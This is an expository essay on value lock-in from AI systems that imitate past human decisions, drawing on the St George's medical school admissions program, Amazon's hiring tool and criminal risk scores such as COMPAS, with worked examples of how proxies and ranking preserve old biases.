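# Imitation of past human decisions as a source of value lock-in for AI agents

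## What it means to copy past decisions and to lock in values

Many AI systems learn by imitating people. Engineers collect past cases and the answers people gave, then adjust a model until it gives similar answers to new cases. This works even for skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But the people in the records were following the norms of their time, which are shared standards about what is allowed, required or deserved. A model that has copied these norms may keep applying them after people's norms have changed. When the values behind such norms stay dominant and become very hard to revise, writers on AI call this value lock-in.

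Suppose a bank in 1965 has a file of ten thousand mortgage applications, each listing the applicant's income, job, address, sex and marital status, along with a loan officer's decision. O'Neil (2016) recalls in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, her book on harmful scoring systems, that in many cases the loan officers of the recent past routinely shut out whole races, and women altogether. The bank fits a model to the file, uses it to sort new applications, and never replaces it. A woman who applies today gets the answer an officer would have given her in 1965, even though the officers are long gone and perhaps nobody now at the bank would defend their reasons. The case is artificial, since US law now prohibits linking race or sex to a credit score, but it includes all the parts of the problem.

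### How a model learns from recorded decisions

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, a dozen or so in a simple credit score and many billions in a large language model. Each application in the bank's file is an example, and the officer's decision is its label, the answer the model has to predict. The adjustable numbers start at arbitrary values. For each application, the model produces a probability of approval, say 0.7. The training program computes a penalty that grows with the gap between that probability and the label (1 for approved, 0 for refused), then changes each adjustable number slightly to reduce the penalty. It goes through the whole file many times, until the average penalty stops falling. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes this method, usually called supervised learning, as one in which the model learns to identify and respond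 to patterns in labelled data.

The procedure rewards agreement with the officers and nothing else. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and job, they approved 60 in 100 married men and 20 in 100 single women. A flexible model that can see sex and marital status reaches its lowest average penalty by putting out about 0.6 for the men and 0.2 for the women. No term in the penalty depends on whether the officers were right. (A bank could instead use an outcome label, which records what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower defaulted. That changes what the model copies, though it does not remove the officers from the picture, since they chose who got a loan in the first place.)

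Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The correct answer is whatever the writer wrote next, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples, feedback or written principles. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this second stage, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

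One common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Nobody can write the reward for a quality like helpfulness as a formula, so people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The comparisons are also human decisions, which particular people made in a particular year. *ProgressGym* (2024), a project on training AI systems to follow moral change, objects to the method because the preference data contain the moral blind spots of the present, which the model inherits. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that values therefore enter a model through both the training text and the feedback.

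An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal instead of giving a single answer. The simplest way to train one by imitation is behaviour cloning, which is again supervised learning, with recorded situations as the inputs and people's actions as the labels. The bank's model gives one answer per applicant. An agent trained on records of the officers' working day would also copy whom they phoned for a missing document and whose file they left until last. Gabriel and Ghazavi think that engineers can load a richer set of values into AI systems than into simpler artefacts, partly because AI systems can act in a wider range of circumstances. We can ask whether an agent is compassionate, meaning how it would act across many circumstances, but the question makes no sense for a pencil.

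### What counts as lock-in

Value lock-in is a state in which a set of values stays dominant and has become very hard to revise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that most research on aligning AI with human values never defines moral values, or defines them too loosely. Gabriel and Ghazavi use "value" for what ought to be promoted in the world, such as justice or well-being. Norms are more concrete. A loan officer who valued stable households might follow the norm that single women do not get mortgages, and the record of past decisions would then show that norm, applied case after case, rather than the value behind it.

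Definitions of value lock-in differ in how permanent it must be. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* reserves the term for a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered", a standard that nothing in banking could meet. Qiu and colleagues require only that some values hold a dominant and persistent position, with the alternatives dwindling or gone. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) says that a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer possibilities have any real probability afterwards. For values on a global scale, this means that all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

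The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this last definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave would exclude societies whose rulers could change them at any time but never will, which he regards as one of the central cases. The looser definition has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree.

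Under the working definition, the bank's norms are locked in only if they are both dominant and hard to revise. One old-fashioned lender does not make its norms dominant, because an applicant it refuses can go to another. If every lender in the country buys the same score, applying elsewhere will not help her. But even a score that every lender uses is not hard to revise if they could replace it within days.

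Lock-in is easily confused with three related ideas, the first of which is bias. A model is biased if its answers at a given time depart systematically from some standard, such as equal treatment of equally reliable borrowers. The bank's model was biased when it went into service, and if the bank had thrown it out a year later, there would have been bias but no lock-in. A model can also pass every fairness test of its period and still carry forward a norm that later generations reject, because the tests come from the same period. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models, that an auditor has to know beforehand which social categories matter, and may miss a group that nobody thought to check.

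Value drift is change in values over time, whether or not the change is an improvement. Society's values drifted between 1965 and today, while the model's stayed the same. Engineers usually treat drift in an AI system as a fault, with good reason, because a system whose goals keep changing is hard to trust. Yet everything they do to prevent drift also makes the system's present values harder to change. Measures against either drift or lock-in can therefore make the other more likely.

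Path dependence means that earlier choices shape later options. Once the bank has bought a model, it stores its data in the model's format, trains its staff to use it and writes contracts around it, so switching gets more expensive each year. Ordinary path dependence like this can still be reversed, at a price that somebody may be willing to pay. Forethought's essay treats lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, so the two differ only in degree. Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude from path dependence that designers should think about values early, while they still have latitude.

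### Where the idea comes from

The idea that technology can hold values in place predates machine learning. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace it to Langdon Winner's 1980 article *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, whose best-known example is low bridges in New York. In Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses had the bridges built low to limit public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. Such bridges continue to limit access whatever later residents think about segregation.

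O'Neil applied the idea to statistical models, writing that "Big Data processes codify the past. They do not invent the future." If a college had adopted an admissions model in the early 1960s, she argued, few women would be going to college even now, because the model would have learned largely from successful men. Human decision making can evolve, she claimed, while automated systems stay "stuck in time until engineers dive in to change them". In Lenny Letter's *Big Data, Big Problems*, she described a case where engineers do step in, with good intentions, but the model still repeats the past. Suppose Fox News wanted to repair its reputation after the exit of Roger Ailes, whom O'Neil accused of two decades of systemic discrimination against women anchors, and let a model choose the next presenters. The model would learn from the company's records that women do not succeed there, and would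 filter them out.

The phrase "value-lock" entered the discussion of language models in 2021, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues used it for the risk that technology built on such models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They treated this risk separately from bias. They argued that social movements change norms partly by changing language. As Black Lives Matter grew, for instance, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to articles on earlier incidents. A model trained before such a shift misses it, and one trained afterwards may miss it too if the new language is a small fraction of the data or if the press ignored the movement. Bender, Gebru and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford, at 2021 costs, to retrain their models often enough to keep up. They saw fine-tuning (further training on a smaller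 set of text) as a possible solution, provided that somebody selected the text with care.

Gabriel and Ghazavi explicitly connected the two literatures in the same year. They wrote that the old concern about technology locking in values had already reached machine learning, where people usually discuss it as "algorithmic bias". They added that automated decisions about credit, education or healthcare can compound a disadvantage by hiding where it came from and prolonging its influence.

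MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the term to its widest audience and applied it on a much larger scale. The book compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may then set into something beautiful or deformed. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical reading on Crooked Timber, identifies the argument's main claims: society is relatively plastic now, people can shape its future values, and history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". MacAskill argues that values might become fixed through artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across different domains. Such a system could copy itself, outlive its makers and enforce their values indefinitely.

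These two uses of the term describe different dangers. In O'Neil's and Bender's cases, a company automates a task with the data it has and unintentionally carries over an old norm. In the most vivid of MacAskill's scenarios, somebody powerful determines the future on purpose. A passage in the 2025 essay describes a possibility between these two. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's remark that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and wonders whether moral progress works in the same way. If it does, people may entrench "the prevailing moral norms of the time" when they become able to design their successors, most of them AI systems. This wouldn't require a dictator, only that the makers of each new generation of systems prefer successors who agree with them, and imitation produces such successors by default.

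### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about imitation can be set out as an argument:

1. Past decisions express the norms of the period in which people made them.
2. A model trained on those decisions reproduces the norms.
3. The reproduced norms persist and shape later decisions.
4. Some of those norms are wrong, and people would otherwise have revised them.

If all four hold, imitation keeps wrong norms in force that would have lapsed without it.

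If past decisions do express norms, the bank's file records both the applicants' finances and the officers' idea of who deserves a mortgage. Separating the two requires information from outside the file. If training also reproduces the norms, the model applies the officers' unwritten standard, even if nobody at the bank holds it or knows what it was.

Copying past decisions may lead to lock-in if the copy persists. An officer decided a few hundred applications a year and then retired, whereas one model can decide all of them for as long as it runs, and its decisions can become the records from which the next model learns. Qiu and colleagues formally model a related loop between AI systems and their users. How long such effects last is in dispute. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that AI systems could eventually hold to a goal more firmly than people do, since designers could build them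 without the competing desires for status or survival that most humans have. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to MacAskill in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, says that immortality does not make values stable. He argues that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, as do the values in software, which also "consistently rots".

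Preserving a past norm is regrettable only if the last premise is true. The officers of 1965 presumably also had a norm against taking bribes, and nobody minds if a model preserves that one. The premise contains two claims. The first is that a norm was wrong, which requires some standard by which later norms can be better than earlier ones, not just different. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the hardest version of this problem in a footnote. They ask what to say about the design of technology when a whole society is wrong, and how that society could find its blind spots before building them into AI.

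The other claim is about what people would have done without the model. O'Neil gives the example of IBM, which announced medical benefits for its employees' same-sex partners in 1996, after decades in which personnel policies there and at other companies had, as she puts it, codified discrimination. IBM's stated reason was mainly competitive rather than moral, since most of its rivals for skilled staff already offered the benefits. O'Neil doubts that similar pressure would change most harmful scoring models, because the firms that profit from them think the models are working fine.

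## What a model keeps when it copies human decisions

Whether a model reproduces the norms behind past decisions depends partly on what its makers train it to predict. A medical school that wants help sorting applications, for example, could train a model on its panel's past decisions to interview or reject applicants. It could instead train the model on a later outcome, such as whether each student passed the final exams. Or it could ask people moral questions directly, such as whether a school may reject a woman because she might take time off to raise children, and train the model on their answers.

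These labels can conflict. A panel's decision combines its estimate of an applicant with its idea of who belongs in medicine and its mood that afternoon. An exam result leaves out the idea of who belongs, but it exists only for applicants who were admitted, just as the bank's record of defaults covers only people who received loans. Rearrest, a common outcome label in criminal justice, also depends on whom the police were watching. A stated moral judgement may not match the same person's behaviour, as when a panel member sincerely says that sex should not count but still marks women down. A model trained on the statement and a model trained on the marks will then treat the same applicant differently.

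*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguishes actuarial models, which are fitted to outcomes, from bootstrapping models, which are fitted to a judge's own predictions. Imitation is bootstrapping in this sense, because the model is trained on past decisions without data on what happened to the people they affected.

### What the objective rewards

Here, the recorded situation s is everything in the application, and the recorded action a is either interview or reject. A model π gives each possible action a probability, π(a | s). Imitation means finding the π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, in practice by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded cases. The penalty in the bank example is usually the negative of this sum.

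Suppose the panel admitted a fraction p of the applicants whose files look alike to the model, and the model gives each of them a probability q of admission. Its average score on this group is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). The slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the score is highest. This is why the bank's model reproduced the officers' approval rates.

When several people made the decisions, the model learns their average. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a group of experts where each case is labelled by one expert, picked at random with equal probability. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the best copy gives every action the mean of the probabilities the experts gave it. That average may be a policy nobody held. If one loan officer approved every single woman and another refused every one, the copy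 would give approval a probability of 0.5. A copy that acts by drawing at random from these averaged probabilities can't beat the best of its experts, because its expected score is the mean of theirs.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply, and the panel admits 300 of the men and 200 of the women. A model that copies these decisions, is given each applicant's sex and admits men and women at the rates it learned will keep the full gap of 10 percentage points.

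Now suppose the school deletes sex from the files but leaves in a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about the excluded one, such as a hobby or a previous school. The proxy matches sex 90% of the time, and the panel ignored it. Then 900 men and 100 women have the "male" value, and the panel admitted 270 of those men and 20 of those women, or 29% overall. Of the 100 men and 900 women with the "female" value, it admitted 30 and 180, or 21% overall. The model learns these two rates. Nine men in ten get the higher rate and one in ten gets the lower, so men's average chance of admission is 28.2%. The same calculation for women gives 21.8%. Although the model never saw anyone's sex, the gap is still 6.4 points, nearly two thirds of the original.

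Schools usually rank applicants and fill places from the top, rather than admitting people by lottery. If this school ranks the same 2,000 people by the proxy model's score, everyone with the male value ranks above everyone with the female value, and the 500 places go to half of the 1,000 people with the male value. With ties broken at random, 450 men and 50 women get in.

| Who decides | Men admitted | Women admitted | Gap in points |
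|---|---|---|---|
| The panel | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Copy that sees sex, admitting at the learned rates | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Copy that sees only the proxy, admitting at the learned rates | 28.2% | 21.8% | 6.4 |
| Copy that sees only the proxy, ranking to fill 500 places | 45% | 5% | 40 |

A real school would also have grades, which would spread out the scores and make the result less lopsided. But a ranking can amplify even a weak prejudice in the records, because it places 0.29 above 0.21 just as it would place 0.99 above 0.01.

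### Why copies often beat the people they copy

Human decisions contain both random and systematic error. Random error leads a judge to decide the same file differently on Monday and Friday, while systematic error pushes decisions in the same direction every time. A model that learns averages loses most of the random error but keeps the systematic error, so the model can be more accurate than the people it copies and just as prejudiced.

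*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether formulas fitted to clinical psychologists' judgments were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. Twenty-nine psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical formula correlated .31 with the diagnosis, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

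His equation for the comparison explains the difference. The formula's accuracy (.31) is the product of how well the best possible weights predict the diagnosis (.46) and how closely the psychologist's weights resemble the best ones (.68). The psychologist's accuracy is this product multiplied by a third number for consistency (.77), plus a term for any valid insight that a weighted sum misses. Inconsistency lowers the .31 to about .24, and the insight raises it only to .28.

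Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings produced a pooled judge with a correlation of .35. A formula fitted to the pooled judge reached .33, so modelling no longer helped, because pooling had already removed most of the random error. The formula that reached .46 used the same 11 scores, so the gap between the two formulas comes entirely from their weights. The psychologists as a group had weighted the scales wrongly, and averaging their ratings could not correct a mistake they shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a simulation of them will misuse it too.

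*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects five comparisons of human judges with formulas fitted to their judgments. In one, students predicted other students' first-year grades with a correlation of .33, and formulas fitted to their predictions reached .50. Dawes and Corrigan then replaced the fitted weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each fact should count. The random formulas averaged .51, and equal weights reached .60. The judges' sense of how much each fact matters therefore added nothing to the formulas' accuracy, and what they contributed was the choice of facts and the direction of each. A prejudice also consists of a fact that people take into account and a direction in which they count it, so even a crude copy of their decisions keeps it.

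A model of a human judge usually has only a small advantage over the judge, at least when the judge is an expert. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of .07. The gain was .12 over novices but .03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

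Generative models, which learn to continue a sequence, can show a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The training data included moves and results but not ratings or the rules. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. This happened only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely move nearly every time instead of sampling moves in proportion to their learned probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show that low temperature works as a majority vote among the players. Most weak players avoid any particular blunder, so the vote removes it. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because their moves varied less and the vote had less to correct.

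The authors stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later called error removal "skill denoising" and added two other routes, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Following the majority filters out mistakes that only a few people make, but it can strengthen a prejudice that most of them share. The bank's officers approved 60 in 100 married men and 20 in 100 otherwise similar single women. A model that always gives the likelier answer approves all of these men and refuses all of these women. The same step that lets the chess model play better than the people it learned from makes the bank's model discriminate more than the officers did.

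### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case of a copied norm comes from a London medical school. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen of St George's began writing a program to screen applicants, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that Franglen wanted to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and that the school also hoped to remove inconsistencies between staff. He studied how staff made their choices, wrote a program that did the same, and kept adjusting it himself until by 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

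Only about a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there, found out by accident in November 1986. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an open door and seeing an administrator, William Evans, using the program. Collier asked him to enter the candidate on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When the same candidate was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the candidate would have been interviewed with a 19 but rejected with a 37. When Collier told Franglen that the program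 was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission's 1988 inquiry found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in admissions. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The commission could have served a formal notice on the school but decided against it. It criticised the staff, because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in computerised selection find out what the program does, that no one be solely responsible for any stage, and that application forms include a question on racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

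According to the editorial, the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". St George's had a better record than most London medical schools: about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Without figures for applicants, those percentages don't show which school discriminated more, but they give no reason to think that schools with human screeners were fairer.

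Amazon's recruiting software picked up a bias against women through proxies for sex. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that a team had been working since 2014 on software that gave job candidates one to five stars. The software had learned from patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and by 2015 it was clear that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* reports that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges. The technology was also returning results almost at random by the time Amazon shut the project down, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018).

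### Is a copied bias easier to correct?

Defenders of automated decisions reply that people can at least find and fix a bias in a program. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi collect several versions of this view before disputing it. The law professor Orly Lobel argues that AI can detect discrimination early. Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón grant that badly designed algorithms can worsen historical inequalities, but hold that well-designed ones can reduce the problems of unaided human decisions.

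Collier's discovery is good evidence for the reply. He changed two entries on a screen and saw the result at once. Nobody can run that test on a panel, because its members would remember the first version of the file and might guess why they were being shown a second. A school can also remove a term from a formula in an afternoon.

But at St George's nobody removed it for four years. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier, worried about how the school selected students, wrote four letters to the dean and got one reply, which did not address the question. The program was easy to inspect throughout, but the people who could have inspected it either did not look or did not object to what they saw.

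Removing the offending term may not be enough either, as the 6.4 points in the admissions example show. A school has to know its applicants' sex and race to find out whether the remaining inputs act as proxies for them, which is why the commission wanted the question on the form. Solove and Matsumi add that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, and that automation shifts decisions towards whatever is easy to quantify. This is a stronger objection to relying on people to check the output than to testing the program itself, as Collier did.

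His test worked because he already knew which entries to change. Bender, Gebru and colleagues said an auditor must know this beforehand. By 1986 racial discrimination in admissions was illegal, and he had studied it for years. Agents will be harder to test this way because they don't produce a single score to compare.

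## Recidivism scores built on an earlier period of policing

Most risk scores in American criminal courts predict events, unlike the St George's program, which copied the decisions of the people whose work it took over. COMPAS, the best known, is a commercial product that estimates, among other things, how likely police are to arrest a defendant again. Rearrest is an outcome label, so fitting a model to it does not reward agreement with a judge. Dawes would have called COMPAS an actuarial model.

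*Danger Ahead*, a 2018 article by Koepke and Robinson on risk scores in bail hearings, describes how developers usually build a scoring tool. They test many facts about past defendants, sometimes hundreds, and keep those that best predict trouble. Each fact earns points, so a defendant under thirty might get three points and an older one only one. The total places the defendant in a band such as "low risk" or "high risk", and a separate table, the decision-making framework, gives a recommendation for each band. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, uses a secret formula. According to *Psychological AI*, US courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants, although it predicts no better than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

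*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), made COMPAS widely known by calling the software biased against Black people. Koepke and Robinson summarise the dispute that followed. In Broward County, Florida, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven went on to reoffend, so the score indicated about the same risk for both groups. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool cannot equalise both measures. The dispute concerned groups at a single time, but a tool that treats them acceptably at launch can still go wrong later.

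### How police and judges shape the record

Past decisions enter these scores by two routes, one of which is policing. An offence counts as a rearrest only if police make an arrest. Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants before trial and 300 of them commit an offence. If police arrest half of the 300, the rearrest rate is 15%. If a later police chief tells officers to leave minor offences alone and they arrest only a quarter, the rate falls to 7.5%. A tool fitted to data from the first period will still predict 15% in the second, twice the correct figure, although defendants behave as before. The tool also uses past arrests as an input, so a man who grew up on a heavily patrolled street starts with more points than one who did the same things elsewhere.

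Judges affect the record by choosing whom to release. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a burglary, so nobody learns what he would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision favored, as in the bank's record of defaults. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the system it is supposed to improve.

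The missing outcomes can distort a score in either direction. Judges see things that the file leaves out, such as a defendant threatening a witness in the courtroom. If they jail the defendants who do this, the people they release are safer than others with the same file, and a tool fitted to the released group will understate the risk of the rest. But a harsh rule can also prevent the evidence that it is too harsh from being recorded. If a county's judges always jailed people without a fixed address, its records contain no such person who went free and came back for trial. The developer has to guess, and a cautious guess repeats the judges' rule, which is about as close as a tool fitted to outcomes comes to copying judges.

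### New York's judges compared with an algorithm

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges. They first had to deal with selective labels, meaning that outcomes were known only for defendants whom judges had released. They used the records of more than 700,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the model's main label was a missed court date. They fitted the model to released defendants, using facts such as age, current charge and criminal history, but not race.

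Their solution relied on the fact that New York courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved after release. They let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Every outcome in this comparison was observed, because the algorithm never releases anyone a judge jailed.

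The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the algorithm could also release people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated how these people would have behaved from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, and they checked how much the results depended on these estimates. With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm reduced missed court dates (which the study calls "crime") by up to 24.7%. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in jail.

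In a later paper, covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan also finds errors in New York judges' decisions. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from a defendant's characteristics. A model trained to imitate these judges would repeat their mistakes, which is a strong argument for training on outcomes instead. But Kleinberg and colleagues fitted and tested their outcome-trained model on cases from the same few years, so their results don't show how well such a model works on later cases.

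### Scores that outlast a reform

Koepke and Robinson, writing about bail reform, use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that revive old data after the conditions that produced it have gone. A county that wants to jail fewer people often buys a risk score and, at about the same time, starts texting defendants reminders of their court dates. Many people miss court because they forget the date or can't leave work, and comparatively few because they have fled. In a New York City experiment, simple text reminders reduced missed court dates by 21%, and more informative ones by 26%. But the score is based on data from years when nobody sent reminders, so it estimates how likely a defendant is to return without one.

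Suppose that 35% of defendants in some risk band used to miss court, and that the county's framework recommends jail for any risk above 30%. If a reform such as court reminders reduces missed dates by 26%, the true figure falls to about 26%. The risk tool, also a reform, still estimates 35%, so the framework still recommends jail for people whose actual risk is now below its threshold.

Ending money bail can also lower the true risk, because time in jail seems to make later offending more likely. Koepke and Robinson cite an estimate by Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson for Harris County, Texas, where many defendants stayed in jail with bail set at the $500 minimum. If the county had released them, 40,000 more people would have gone free between 2008 and 2013, and they would have committed 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours.

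Koepke and Robinson checked whether scores overstate risk by comparing developers' forecasts with later results for two tools. One was the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, revised in 2012, a year before the state's bail reform. The other was the Public Safety Assessment, which many states and counties use. The figures below are for each tool's highest-risk band.

| Tool and place | Outcome | Forecast | Observed |
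|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado tool, Denver, 2014 | Missed court | 49% | 23% |
| Colorado tool, Denver, 2014 | New offence | 42% | 20% |
| Colorado tool, Mesa, 2014 | Missed court | 49% | 15% |
| Colorado tool, Mesa, 2014 | New offence | 42% | 28% |
| Public Safety Assessment, later test sites | Missed court | 40% | 30% |
| Public Safety Assessment, later test sites | New criminal activity | 55% | 52% |

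The Colorado gaps are large, but the reform may not be the main cause. The developers expected 31% of defendants to fall into the top two bands. In Denver the share was already 49% in 2012, before the reform became law, and Koepke and Robinson say the reason is unclear. Selective labels may also matter. If Denver's judges kept the most worrying people in the top band in jail, those they released would do better than forecast even if the tool were fully up to date. The Public Safety Assessment figures compare different places as well as different years, and its forecasts of new crime were nearly right. The mechanism is convincing, but these tables don't show how much of the error it explains.

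### A generation that the models got wrong

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, isolated the effect of time more cleanly. They used data on 1,057 people from a long-running project that recruited children across Chicago's neighbourhoods in the mid-1990s. They fitted models to people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether police would arrest them between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to people from the same city born in the mid-1990s.

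A model using six facts, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty, was accurate for the older group but overpredicted arrest by 89% for the younger group. Among younger people to whom it gave a 40% chance of arrest, about 21% were arrested. A fuller model with 35 facts did better but still overpredicted by 56%. The error appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups examined, so it is separate from racial bias. Adding whether police had arrested the person at 17 or 18 reduced the error, but even the fuller model then overpredicted later arrests by about 35%.

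Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice* explains that the younger group had grown up while crime was falling and policing was changing. An earlier analysis of the same data found that changes in behaviour and enforcement contributed about equally to the difference in arrests. About half of what became outdated in the scores was therefore a pattern of police decisions.

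Lowering every score by the same proportion would not be enough to fix such a model, because the meaning of individual facts had changed as well. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher one in the younger. Montana and colleagues also fitted new models to the younger group and compared the rankings. On average, only 53% of the people the old models placed in the riskiest quarter were also there under the new ones. A court using an old model would therefore overestimate the risk of arrest in general and often misidentify the people at highest risk.

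The 89% comes from the researchers' own models and a sample of the general population, so it is not an error rate for COMPAS or any other tool in use. Scores for defendants rely more on criminal history and usually predict over shorter periods, though Montana and colleagues still found the bias when they shortened the prediction window and lengthened the arrest history. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, and a tool fitted in a quiet period could instead underpredict in a more violent one. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had already warned, in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, that a tool that is well calibrated for one generation, as COMPAS may be, will not necessarily be so for the next.

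Tools often stay in use long enough for this to matter. Montana and colleagues report that gaps of ten or even more than fifteen years between updates are common. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed a score to predict missed court dates in 2003 and used it without an update until 2020.

### Stale facts and stale norms

The errors in Chicago were factual: the models contained outdated rates, and anyone with recent records could show that they were wrong. An outdated norm is harder to detect. Bail requires a judgement about which risks, and what level of risk, justify jailing someone whom no court has convicted, and no record of outcomes can show that 30% is the wrong cut-off. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) notes that courts use factual predictions of reoffending to reach normative judgements about bail, sentencing and probation. In practice, the framework largely determines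 how predictions become judgements, and Koepke and Robinson complain that this happens without public debate.

The accepted grounds for jailing people before trial have changed before. For most of American history, bail served only to bring defendants back for trial, and the Supreme Court still described it that way in 1951. In the 1970s and 1980s, lawmakers increasingly let judges detain people because they seemed dangerous, and the Court approved the practice in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Many current tools therefore score the chance of a new arrest as well as a missed court date. A county could refit such a tool every month and keep its forecasts accurate without reconsidering whether dangerousness is a good reason to jail someone before trial. Koepke and Robinson doubt that *Salerno* was rightly decided, and fear that scores will entrench the ruling by making a vague idea of danger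 look scientific.

This example complicates the argument about lock-in because the newer norm is the harsher one. A tool from 1951 that scored only missed court dates would have preserved a standard that some reformers now want back. Whether that would have been a loss depends on which standard is better, and we can't tell that from which came first.

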